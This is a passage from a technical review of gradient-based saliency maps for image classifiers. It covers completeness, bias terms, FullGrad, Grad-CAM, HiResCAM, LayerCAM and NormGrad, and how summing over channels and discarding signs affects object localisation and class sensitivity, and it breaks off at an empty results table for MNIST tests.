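By the theorem, a map with one number for each input value cannot in general satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. An input of $D$ values gives a map of $D$ numbers, but a region's linear function has $D + 1$ parameters, the $D$ weights and $b$. Under weak dependence, at least two different linear functions must therefore have the same map. Completeness would then require one rule to recover both functions' scores from that map and the image, for every image in the region. This is impossible because two different linear functions can't agree throughout a region.

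The scores $2x + 1$ and $2x + 5$ both have a gradient of 2, so no rule that uses only the gradient and $x$ can distinguish them.

The counting step relies on the unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with $w$ and $b$, as one would expect of a usable saliency method. Without continuity, $D$ numbers could in principle encode $D + 1$, because one number can store two by alternating their digits. Such a code jumps erratically when its inputs change slightly, which a continuous map cannot do, so the theorem holds under this assumption.

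The plain gradient has weak dependence but is not complete. Integrated gradients are complete, relative to a baseline, but lack weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost with a function of two inputs. It equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give

| Input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
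|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three points lie in the region where the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, so a small change in $x_1$ changes the score three times as much as the same change in $x_2$. Yet $x_2$ gets a larger attribution than $x_1$ at the first point and an equal one at the second.

This function jumps when one input crosses 1 before the other, which a ReLU network can't do. But the ranking can also flip without jumps, as it does for $f = 2x_2 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. The gradient is (3, 2) wherever $x_1$ is above 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) are (3, 4) at (2, 2) and (9, 8) at (4, 4), so the ranking flips even though both points are in the same region.

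The full-gradient decomposition avoids the conflict by keeping more numbers. For this last function, it stores the gradient (3, 2) and a bias-gradient of −3, which are the same at both points. At (2, 2) they give 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, and at (4, 4) they give 12 + 8 − 3 = 17, the correct score each time. For a network with $F$ biases, it stores $D + F$ numbers.

But the theorem does not apply to a representation with $D + 1$ numbers, as Armenta notes. Armenta gets the extra number by collecting all the bias terms for a class into a single value, $c = f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot x$. The gradient and $c$ are both constant within a region, and together with the image they recover the score. So the theorem shows that a gradient map omits information, but it doesn't justify drawing a separate map for every bias. The theorem also applies to FullGrad's final map, which again has one number for each pixel.

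### An exact decomposition at every layer

Grabska-Barwińska asked whether exactness has anything to do with the quality of a map. She started by showing that the full-gradient decomposition is one of many. Everything above layer $l$ is itself a ReLU network, which takes that layer's activations as its input. The same proof therefore gives

$$f = \sum_{k,u} a^{l}_k(u)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a^{l}_k(u)} \;+\; \text{the bias terms of all layers above } l .$$

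If $l$ is the input, this is the full-gradient decomposition. Choosing a later layer removes the biases below it from the list. In her example, VGG-16 gave a photograph of a gazelle a score of 23.7 for the gazelle class. Gradient × activation at layer 6 and the bias terms of layers 7 to 16 summed to exactly that score.

The lower biases have not vanished from the sum. An active unit's activation equals its bias plus its weighted inputs, so gradient × activation splits into

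$$g_k(u)\,a_k(u) = g_k(u)\,b_k + g_k(u) \sum_{c,d} w_{k,c}(d)\, x_c(u+d).$$

The first term is the bias-gradient. In a simple chain of layers, the second term, summed over the whole layer, equals the total of gradient × activation one layer down. So each layer's total is the total for the layer below plus its own bias terms. In the one-unit network, the total is 9 at the input, 7.5 at the hidden unit and 8 at the output. An activation map therefore already includes the effect of its own layer's biases and, through its inputs, of all the biases below.

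Because of this overlap, adding the activation maps of several layers does not decompose the score. In a network without biases, each layer's map adds up to $f$, so the maps of ten layers would add up to $10f$. Like FullGrad's maps, Grabska-Barwińska's merged maps lose completeness, but they are computed from a different quantity.

### Activation maps against bias maps

She then compared the two kinds of map on VGG-16. For each layer she summed gradient × activation over the channels, did the same for the bias-gradients, took absolute values and enlarged the results to the size of the image. Her test removes pixels in order, starting with the least salient, until the network changes its classification. With a good map, more of the image can be removed before this happens. As a control she repeated the removal with maps the same method had produced for other images. These maps have similar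 textures but the wrong content.

The activation maps did better at every layer, with p-values ranging from below $10^{-5}$ at layer 3 to below $10^{-130}$ at the last convolutional layer. At that last layer, the bias map for the gazelle was strongest around the edges of the picture. With another method of enlarging the maps, the effect was half as large and the difference at layer 11 was no longer statistically significant.

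To test completeness more directly, she set the biases to zero. This ruined most of the classifiers she surveyed that use batch normalisation, but five of the six without it lost less than 1% in accuracy. She then trained a ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, to reproduce its original outputs while she gradually shrank its biases to zero, including the stored means and shifts. It kept more than 99% of its performance.

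In the original ResNet-50, gradient × activation summed to a negative number at many layers, even though the gazelle class score was 18.3. The biases after those layers contributed more than the entire score. In the version without biases, every layer's map summed to the class score of 20.2, as the theory requires.

The signed maps of most layers improved. Large areas no longer switched from positive to negative, and the maps did better in the pixel test. But the maps from the top two layers, which were the best, did not improve. Once she took absolute values, the change was small at most other layers too. She concluded that completeness is not essential for a useful map, and she attributed FullGrad's success to its merging of many layers. On VGG-16, her merged activation maps from only the top three layers beat her FullGrad baseline.

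Hesse and colleagues provide separate evidence that image classifiers can work without biases. When they trained networks from scratch without them, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) fell from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG-16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a ResNet-50 variant. In such networks, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so a single backward pass computes integrated gradients exactly.

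### How much the biases matter

The two positions are partly about different things. Srinivas and Fleuret are right that ignoring biases can leave out a large part of the score, as the negative totals in ResNet-50 confirm. Wang and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which the bias part of a network alone classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, where guessing would give 1%. This need not mean that the bias values themselves carry the information, because the image determines which units are active and so which biases reach the output.

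Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that an explanation should respond to every parameter that affects the score. Changing the output bias changes the score but not the input gradient. The full list of gradients and bias terms meets this requirement, but FullGrad's saliency map doesn't because it omits the biases of fully connected layers, including the output bias.

Grabska-Barwińska's comparison supports mapping gradient × activation rather than bias-gradients, but it doesn't establish that this is better than FullGrad as published. Her baseline adds the signed bias-gradients of a layer before taking absolute values. FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each channel before adding, which prevents channels from cancelling and removes the sizes of the biases. A fair test would merge gradient × activation and bias-gradients in both of these ways. The direct comparison also covers only VGG-16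 and uses a test that she designed herself.

Two other studies also suggest that bias terms add little. In the chest X-ray study by Özer and Öksüz, bias maps from the last block were useless for locating objects, while maps that included activations worked well. Mehri and colleagues tested bias terms in image transformers, using a variant of FullGrad that adds gradient × activation at every layer. Their corrections to the gradients in the backward pass raised its average score for outlining objects from 43.4 to 67.9 across seven models. Leaving out all the bias terms in one of these models, EVA2-S, meant the sum was no longer exact, but its results on five measures fell by only 0.2% to 0.4%. The small drop is not surprising, since gradient × activation already includes the effect of lower biases.

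There is also a theoretical reason not to treat completeness as a mark of quality. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. The theorem covers attributions to input features, not merged maps from hidden layers, but it shows that completeness does not guarantee an informative map.

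The exact sum can still reveal mistakes in a program. Before any post-processing, the input term and all the bias terms should add up to the class score, apart from rounding. Mehri and colleagues ran this check on their own code and found an average error of 0.0 with the corrected gradients and 11.0 without them. In a convolutional network, a mismatch may mean the program has missed the implicit biases of batch normalisation or the biases of the fully connected layers. A map of gradient × activation needs none of these terms, so it is easier to compute correctly, and it is also better supported by the tests so far.

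## Merging the channels of one layer

VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so each position has 512 gradients and 512 activations, which must be reduced to one value in the map. For example, if a position had only three channels, with gradients 2, −1 and 0.5 and activations 1, 4 and 2, the products of gradient and activation would be 2, −4 and 1.

| Reduction | Formula at one position | Value in the example |
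|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gradient | $\max_k \lvert g_k \rvert$ | 2 |
| Signed sum | $\sum_k g_k a_k$ | −1 |
| Norm (NormGrad) | $\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert$ | 10.5 |
| Norm of the positive parts (selective NormGrad) | $\lVert (\mathbf{g} \odot \mathbf{a})_+ \rVert$ | 2.2 |

The largest absolute gradient measures how sensitive the score is to the most influential channel, but leaves out the activations and all the other channels. This loses little at the input, which has three colour channels, but in a layer with 512 channels it discards 511 values.

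Rebuffi and colleagues describe the signed sum as a vote among the channels. Here the second channel's −4 outweighs the +2 and +1 of the others, so the position counts as evidence against the class. A sum near zero can mean either that no channel matters at that position or that several strong ones cancel.

A norm squares its entries, so positive and negative entries don't cancel and the result has no sign. Selective NormGrad first sets negative products to zero, which removes the second channel and leaves $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2$. This filter requires gradients of the class score, because with gradients of the training loss it would keep the evidence against the class.

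### Why the norm factorises

Rebuffi and colleagues wanted a reduction that also works for convolutions, where each position's contribution is a matrix. They chose the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i x_j$, so

$$\lVert \mathbf{g}\mathbf{x}^{\top} \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \sum_j g_i^2 x_j^2 = \Big(\sum_i g_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_j x_j^2\Big) = \lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert^2\, \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 .$$

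In the example this is 5.25 × 21 = 110.25, and its square root is 10.5. For a real 3×3 convolution, $\mathbf{x}$ is the unfolded patch. The program never has to build the matrix, because it only multiplies the lengths of two vectors.

One weakness of NormGrad is that it does not depend on whether a strong gradient and a strong activation belong to the same channel, because shuffling the activations among the channels leaves the two lengths unchanged. With gradients (2, 0) and activations (0, 3), every product is zero and so is the signed sum, but NormGrad gives 6. The activation factor is also the same for every class, which limits how much the map can change from one class to another.

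### How well the reductions locate objects

Rebuffi and colleagues used the pointing game to compare the reductions on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with marked objects. A "difficult" subset contains cases where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. The table gives the percentage of hits for each method at its best layer.

| Reduction | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
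|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gradient | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| Sum of gradients | 80.0 | 62.9 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| Sum of gradient × activation | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 64.8 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |

Summing over channels works well for gradient × activation but badly for gradients alone. A gradient can be large in a channel whose activation is near zero at that position, and such gradients cancel or outweigh the ones that matter. Multiplying by the activation largely removes their contribution.

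The differences are largest on the difficult images, where a method has to pick out one object among several. On these images, NormGrad trails the signed sum by about 10 points on both networks. Keeping only the positive parts closes roughly half of the gap on ResNet-50 and most of it on VGG-16.

### Grad-CAM averages before it multiplies

Grad-CAM has two steps. It first averages each channel's gradient over all $Z$ positions of the layer, which gives one weight per channel. Then it adds up the weighted channels and drops negative values:

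$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u g_k(u), \qquad L(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, a_k(u)\Big).$$

The order matters. Consider one channel with two positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | 3 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM, with a mean gradient of 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the multiplication comes first, position 1 counts as evidence for the class and position 2 as evidence against it. Grad-CAM gives both positions positive values and ranks position 2 higher. The total across positions is 1 when multiplying first and 3 with Grad-CAM. For any channel, the two totals are equal only if gradient and activation are uncorrelated across positions.

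*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes the general problem with averaging the gradients over each channel. Each channel's contribution to the Grad-CAM map always has the same pattern as the channel itself, or that pattern with every sign flipped, even when the gradients indicate a change at only one position.

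The weight $w_k$ is $1/Z$ times the gradient of the channel's shared bias, which sums the gradients at all positions. Positive and negative gradients can therefore cancel, and the channel then disappears from the map.

### When the order makes no difference

The averaging comes from an older method, class activation mapping or CAM (2016), which works only for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Such a network computes the score from the channel means:

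$$f = \beta + \sum_k v_k\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u a_k(u).$$

Here $v_k$ is the linear layer's weight on channel $k$ for the class, and $\beta$ is the bias. CAM weights the channels by $v_k$. The gradient is $v_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging it over positions leaves it unchanged. Before negative values are dropped, CAM, Grad-CAM and the signed sum of gradient × activation therefore give the same map up to the factor $1/Z$, which rescaling removes.

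ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet all end this way. Grad-CAM and the signed sum both did best at ResNet-50's last stage, so their scores on it in the table above are almost the same. VGG-16 does not end this way, so its two maps differ, but their scores are within half a point of each other. Averaging at the last layer seems to do little harm to locating objects.

The network in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) simplifies merging further by reserving a fixed group of channels in its last convolutional layer for each class. The Grad-CAM map for a class is then the unweighted average of its group, and a single forward pass produces the maps for all classes.

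### Keeping the gradient at each position

HiResCAM, the alternative from Draelos and Carin, leaves out the averaging:

$$L(u) = \sum_k g_k(u)\, a_k(u).$$

This is the signed sum under a new name, with a proof that covers the last convolutional layer of any network with only one fully connected layer after it. The gradients at that convolutional layer are the fully connected layer's weights, so the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the score, and a positive cell in the map raised the score by exactly its value.

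The guarantee does not cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, or the earlier layers of any network. It covers ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM gives the same map for that network. HiResCAM has a provable advantage only in networks that feed the last grid into one fully connected layer without averaging it first. Draelos and Carin therefore built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling for their experiments.

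On 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, the average distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the true terms of the score ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition. But Grad-CAM did slightly better at outlining objects, with an IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps mostly found the Grad-CAM map larger, rounder and more focused on the object.

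Draelos and Carin argue that such results should not count in Grad-CAM's favor. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and gets a low IoU. On their CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The argument is sound, but the proof covers the scan network only if it too ends in one fully connected layer.

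*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives a second justification for the signed sum. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's payoff among its members by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which they could join. Cai treats the positions of a layer as the members and the network's output as the payoff. If a linear approximation replaces the rest of the network, each position $u$ adds $\sum_k g_k(u)\,a_k(u)$ regardless of which positions have already joined, so this is its Shapley value. This holds at any layer for the approximation, but in the real network, removing some positions can switch later units on or off and change what the others add.

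LayerCAM also keeps the gradient at each position, but it discards the negative ones:

$$L(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(u)\big)\, a_k(u)\Big).$$

In the three-channel example, LayerCAM gives 2 + 1 = 3, where HiResCAM gives −1. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so channels cannot cancel and the outer ReLU has no effect. The formula guarantees only that a position stays dark unless an active channel there has a positive gradient. It does not divide up the score, and a position can be bright even if the evidence against the class is stronger. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*LayerCAM*, 2021) wanted usable maps from the finer grids of earlier layers, and they supported the method with tests of object localisation and segmentation.

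### Why Grad-CAM fails in earlier layers

Grad-CAM can be computed at any layer, but its quality drops quickly at layers before the last. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that it separates classes much less well in shallower layers. Rebuffi and colleagues measured the drop on ResNet-50 with the pointing game. Grad-CAM did best at the last layer, where it hit 90.3% of all objects and 82.3% of those in the difficult subset. At every earlier layer it did worse than the other methods they plotted, and at most layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which hits 69.6% of all objects and 42.4% of difficult ones.

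They explain this from the formula, which applies the same channel weights at every position, so only the activations can distinguish a cat from a dog. In the last layer some channels respond mainly to cats, but earlier channels respond to edges and textures that both animals have. A channel that responds to both animals is still bright on both after weighting. A method that keeps the gradient at each position can still separate the animals, because the gradient may be high on the cat and low on the dog. In support, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that accuracy rose with depth.

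Results are similar for segmentation. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, turned Grad-CAM maps from each block of a VGG-16 into object outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012. The mean IoU was 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7% and 14.0% for the first four blocks and 25.3% for the last.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, blame the gradients instead. In deep networks, gradients become noisy as they propagate back and change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. They showed that Grad-CAM's channel weights in an earlier layer of ResNet-50 were noisy and nearly flat, so the weights no longer distinguished the useful channels. Relevance-CAM also uses one weight per channel, but computes it by relevance propagation, which passes the class score back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs.

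They compared Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM by average drop, the mean percentage by which the class probability falls when only the most salient half of the pixels remains, so lower is better. At the last stage of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 23.1 and Relevance-CAM 21.5. Two stages earlier, the scores were 74.9 and 39.0. Better channel weights therefore prevented much of the increase at the earlier stage, even though each weight was the same at every position. They helped far less in VGG-16, where Grad-CAM scored 85.4 and Relevance-CAM 72.3 at the third pooling layer.

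Results in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) help to separate the two causes. Qiu and colleagues ran a version of the same test on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation and 2,000 ImageNet images, blurring the less salient half of each image. They included Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. It masks the image with each channel in turn and weights the channel by the network's output for the class.

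| Layer | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 44.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 |
| Third pooling layer | 72.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| Second pooling layer | 83.8 | 57.1 | 30.8 |

Score-CAM also deteriorates badly, even though it doesn't use gradients. LayerCAM uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM but loses only 6.5 points. On VGG-16, the main problem therefore appears to be the single weight per channel, with noisy gradients making it worse. Noise also affects LayerCAM. Qiu and colleagues found that its maps become more speckled in shallower layers.

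Grad-CAM users typically take only the last layer, as Faget and colleagues observe, so many never encounter the problem. It becomes serious for anyone merging maps from several layers.

### Later ways of weighting channels

Most later methods keep one weight per channel. According to *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025), they share the form $\sum_k w_k a_k$ and differ in how they calculate the weights.

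Grad-CAM++ (2018) ignores negative gradients and lets some positions count more than others. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (2025), which combines it with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to detect faked faces, gives the weight as

$$w_k = \sum_u \alpha_k(u)\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(u)\big).$$

The factors $\alpha_k(u)$ come from second and third derivatives. To save time, the method replaces these with squares and cubes of the gradient, which Cai points out is valid only if the score first passes through an exponential function. On VGG-16, Dong and colleagues got a mean IoU of 20.3% with Grad-CAM++ and 25.3% with Grad-CAM, though dropping the negative gradients within Grad-CAM raised its mean IoU to 26.2%.

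XGrad-CAM (2020) replaces the plain average of the gradients with one weighted by the activations:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_u g_k(u)\, a_k(u)}{\sum_u a_k(u)}.$$

In the two-position example, the weight is 1/3, and the map is 1/3 at position 1 and 2/3 at position 2. The total is now 1, which matches gradient × activation, but position 2 still ranks first because the method corrects how much each channel contributes without correcting where it contributes.

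Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, noticed that averaged weights leave traces of other classes in the map. They multiply every channel by a guidance map, the HiResCAM map without its negative values, before taking Grad-CAM's weighted sum. The guidance map is the same for all channels, so it factors out of the sum, leaving the HiResCAM map times the Grad-CAM map. Just before the average pooling of a ResNet-50, the two maps are the same up to a constant, so multiplying them squares the map, which sharpens the contrast but doesn't move the highest point. On ResNet-50, Fahim and colleagues report 59% in the pointing game, against 34% for Grad-CAM. If they used that layer, the gain must come from something else, perhaps how they enlarge and smooth the map.

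Cai's ShapleyCAM adds curvature, the rate at which the gradients change. Before averaging the gradient, it subtracts half the product of the second-derivative matrix and the activations, which requires one extra backward pass. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ResNet-50's last layer, the average drop was 13.85 for ShapleyCAM, 13.84 for Grad-CAM and 67.35 for random channel weights. Sensible weights clearly matter at this layer, but adding curvature made almost no difference.

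*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with ADAPT-CAM, which sets its weights separately for each image. The method starts from the positive gradients, down-weights channels whose curvature is high relative to their gradients, and favors activations that stand out from their surroundings. It then ranks the channels and multiplies the weight of the one at rank $r$ by $e^{-(r-1)/K}$, so weak channels fade out instead of being cut off. It finds $K$ for each image at the bend in the curve of cumulative channel importance.

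On 500 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM's average drop was 19.1, against 54.1 for Grad-CAM and 41.2 for Grad-CAM++. On insertion, where higher is better, it scored 0.530 against 0.508 for Grad-CAM and 0.523 for Score-CAM, a lead well within the noise given standard errors of about 0.013. The much lower average drop may simply reflect a map that covers more of the image, since all of ADAPT-CAM's weights are positive and no channel subtracts from another. Such a map tends to have a lower average drop wherever it points. Absolute values also vary a great deal with the set-up. Cai's figure for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 was about a quarter of Sahar and colleagues' figure. For the convolutional networks, Sahar and colleagues tested only the last layer, so their results don't show whether the new weights would improve maps from earlier layers.

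### Which reduction for which purpose

The signed sum of gradient × activation is the best choice for explaining how a network arrived at a score. It is the only reduction here that keeps evidence against the class and has values that add up to a definite part of the score. On a network like ResNet-50, existing Grad-CAM software works for the last layer if the user removes the final ReLU.

Few methods find or outline an object better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and its tendency to spread beyond the decisive spots helps with this. In earlier layers, LayerCAM is a safer choice, with the signed sum or selective NormGrad as alternatives. The ranking can change with the type of image. On photographs of industrial surfaces with small defects, Dong and colleagues got a mean IoU of 20.5% with single-layer LayerCAM and 25.7% with Grad-CAM, the reverse of their order on everyday photographs.

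NormGrad is well suited to its original purpose of finding the positions that would most change a layer's weights in training. Counting both positive and negative effects is an advantage for that purpose. Taking the largest absolute gradient across channels is mainly useful at the input, where there are few channels to choose from. Just before global average pooling, this method gives the same value at every position.

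## Keeping or discarding the sign

A saliency map has no negative values, so a method that starts from signed products has to eliminate them. It can take absolute values or set negative values to zero with a ReLU, either before or after summing over channels, which gives four possible operations.

### Four ways to remove a minus sign

At one position, let $P$ be the sum of the positive products of gradient and activation, and let $N$ be the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, so the signed sum is $P - N$. The table shows what each operation does to four pairs of channel values.

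| Operation | Result | 3 and 1 | 3 and −3 | 1 and −3 | −3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (signed sum) | $P - N$ | 4 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Absolute value before the sum | $P + N$ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute value after the sum | $\lvert P - N \rvert$ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ReLU before the sum | $P$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU after the sum | $\max(0, P - N)$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FullGrad takes absolute values before summing over channels, so channels never cancel, and evidence against the class makes a position brighter. Grabska-Barwińska's merged maps use the absolute value of the sum, so channels can cancel, but a position that counts against the class overall is still bright.

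LayerCAM applies a ReLU before summing over channels, so a position with channel values of 1 and −3 stays visible even though its total effect is to lower the class score. Grad-CAM applies its ReLU after the sum, so a position is visible only where the evidence for the class outweighs the evidence against it.

A method's name doesn't always identify the operation a program performs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) prints a LayerCAM formula that applies ReLU only after the sum, which makes it HiResCAM with the negative values removed. For channel values of 1 and −3, this formula gives 0 instead of LayerCAM's 1. Conversely, Cai lists LayerCAM and GradCAM-E separately, although they often give the same result. GradCAM-E applies ReLU to each gradient-activation product instead of each gradient, which makes no difference when the activations are never negative.

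### Why maps for different classes become alike

Suppose the most likely class has Grad-CAM weights of 2 and −1 on two channels, and the least likely class has −2 and 1. Their signed maps are exact opposites. If the program takes the absolute values of the weights before combining the channels, both classes have weights of 2 and 1, and their maps are identical.

Summing absolute values makes the map less specific to its class as the number of channels grows. If the 512 products at a position were random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their signed sum would typically be about 23 away from zero, in either direction. The sum of their absolute values would be about 409, give or take 14, for every class. The absolute sum therefore mostly measures how much activity there is at a position, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

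In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested the effect of discarding the sign on VGG-16. They modified Grad-CAM by taking the absolute value just before the sum over channels, an instance of what they call positive aggregation. Using PASCAL VOC 2007 images, they summarised each map by the directions of its edges, then measured class sensitivity by the rank correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes.

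They also devised a restricted pointing game for images with several classes of object. The evaluator makes one map, for the highest-scoring class, instead of one per class as in the ordinary game, and checks the map's highest point against the objects of every class in the image. That point can't lie on both a cat and a dog unless their marked areas overlap, so a method that separates classes should get far fewer hits than in the ordinary game, while a method that produces the same map for every class should get just as many.

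| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game (%) | Restricted game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Positive Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| Positive Grad-CAM, all layers added | 0.92 | 58.1 | 56.2 |
| Positive gradients without activations, last layer | 0.29 | 63.9 | 56.3 |

Grad-CAM loses 25 points in the restricted game, FullGrad loses 8, and positive Grad-CAM loses only 2. Grad-CAM's final map also has no negative values, so the harm comes from dropping signs before adding the channels.

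The correlation of 0.03 probably makes Grad-CAM look better than it is. For the least likely class, most of the signed map may be negative, and the final ReLU then leaves a nearly empty map that doesn't correlate with any other map. The pointing game avoids this problem because it only uses classes that are in the image, and positive aggregation also lowered Grad-CAM's score there by almost 14 points.

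A low correlation between classes can also be misleading, because maps can change with the class without moving to the right object. This happened with Grad-CAM++ at the fourth block, which had a correlation of only 0.23 but scored 36.3% in the ordinary game and 37.1% in the restricted one.

The last row of the table suggests that absolute values are only part of the cause. Without the activations, positive aggregation gave a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for plain gradients at the input pixels. As with NormGrad, multiplying by activations that are the same for every class makes the maps more alike. This may also explain why FullGrad, which uses gradients and biases instead of activations, did better than positive Grad-CAM on this measure.

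The all-layer map's correlation of 0.92 between classes is the most worrying figure for anyone merging layers. Positive Grad-CAM had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 in the first four blocks, and adding those maps to the last layer's map obscured the differences between classes. The all-layer map also changed least when Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones. However, they compared signed and positive Grad-CAM only at the last layer. Grad-CAM separates classes poorly in early layers anyway, so the 0.92 reflects both discarding the sign and the depth of the layers.

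Dropping negative values during the backward pass has an even stronger effect. Guided backpropagation, which does this at every ReLU, produced maps for different classes that had a correlation of 0.99. Two other methods that pass back only or mainly positive information also reached 0.99, but their correlations fell to 0.72 and 0.59 when Khakzar and colleagues removed the preference for positive information.

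*CASE* (2025) found that many activation-based methods still give nearly identical maps for different classes, and that later variants of Grad-CAM have not fixed this.

### Grad-CAM's ablation points the other way

Selvaraju and colleagues had tried absolute gradients themselves, and their results improved slightly on a localisation test using ImageNet's validation images. In this test, the program draws a box around the largest connected region above 15% of the map's maximum. An error means the network predicts the wrong class or the box doesn't match the object.

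| Version of Grad-CAM | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Absolute gradients | 58.19 |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14 |
| No final ReLU | 74.98 |

The two studies are compatible, because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object. When a dog is the only prominent thing in a picture, almost any strong activity is on the dog, so a map that would look the same for "tiger cat" can still produce a good box. Absolute gradients may even help by filling in parts of the dog where channels would otherwise cancel out. Khakzar and colleagues used images with several classes, where a map that is bright on everything often points to the wrong object.

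Selvaraju and colleagues gave this warning about their own test and thought the maps with absolute gradients looked a bit worse. Similarly, guided backpropagation's rule lowered the error by half a point, but the maps separated classes less well.

The formulas also differ slightly. Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient before averaging over positions, so gradients of 3 and −3 at two positions give a weight of 3. Taking the absolute value after averaging gives 0. In both versions every channel has a non-negative weight, so none can subtract from another.

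Removing the final ReLU had a far larger effect, raising the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values mark other classes in the image, so suppressing them improves localisation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a negative cell is below the threshold of 15% of a positive maximum with or without a ReLU, so the box should stay the same. Rescaling is the likely cause. If a map runs from −6 to 4, min-max rescaling moves a neutral value of 0 up to 0.6, well above the threshold, and the box then includes the neutral background.

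Localisation tests generally give little reason to keep signs. In *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that read images and text, applying a ReLU to the gradients before merging them raised the IoU with the object from 24.54 to 33.05 on LLaVA, but by only 0.65 points on another model. *IECLA* (2026), which studies the emotions that pictures evoke, found that non-negative heatmaps can be competitive at locating important regions but can't represent opposing evidence.

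*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a measure that takes sign into account, rewarding positive values inside an expert's outline and negative values outside it. This assumes that evidence against the class lies outside the object, but it can also lie inside, as when a dog's unusually long ears count against "boxer".

### Two tests on MNIST with opposite results

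Srinivas and Fleuret ran two tests on MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on a black background, and found that whether keeping or discarding the sign worked better depended on the test. They trained a small network similar to VGG and left rescaling out of both versions of FullGrad, so the versions differed only in whether they took the absolute value of each channel's map.

The first test turns an 8 into a 3 by erasing the pixels that count for "8" and against "3". The score is the resulting change in the log-odds of the two digits, and a higher score is better. The second test blacks out the least salient 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and measures the relative change in the network's output, so a lower score is better.

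| Test | FullGrad, absolute values | FullGrad, signed | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
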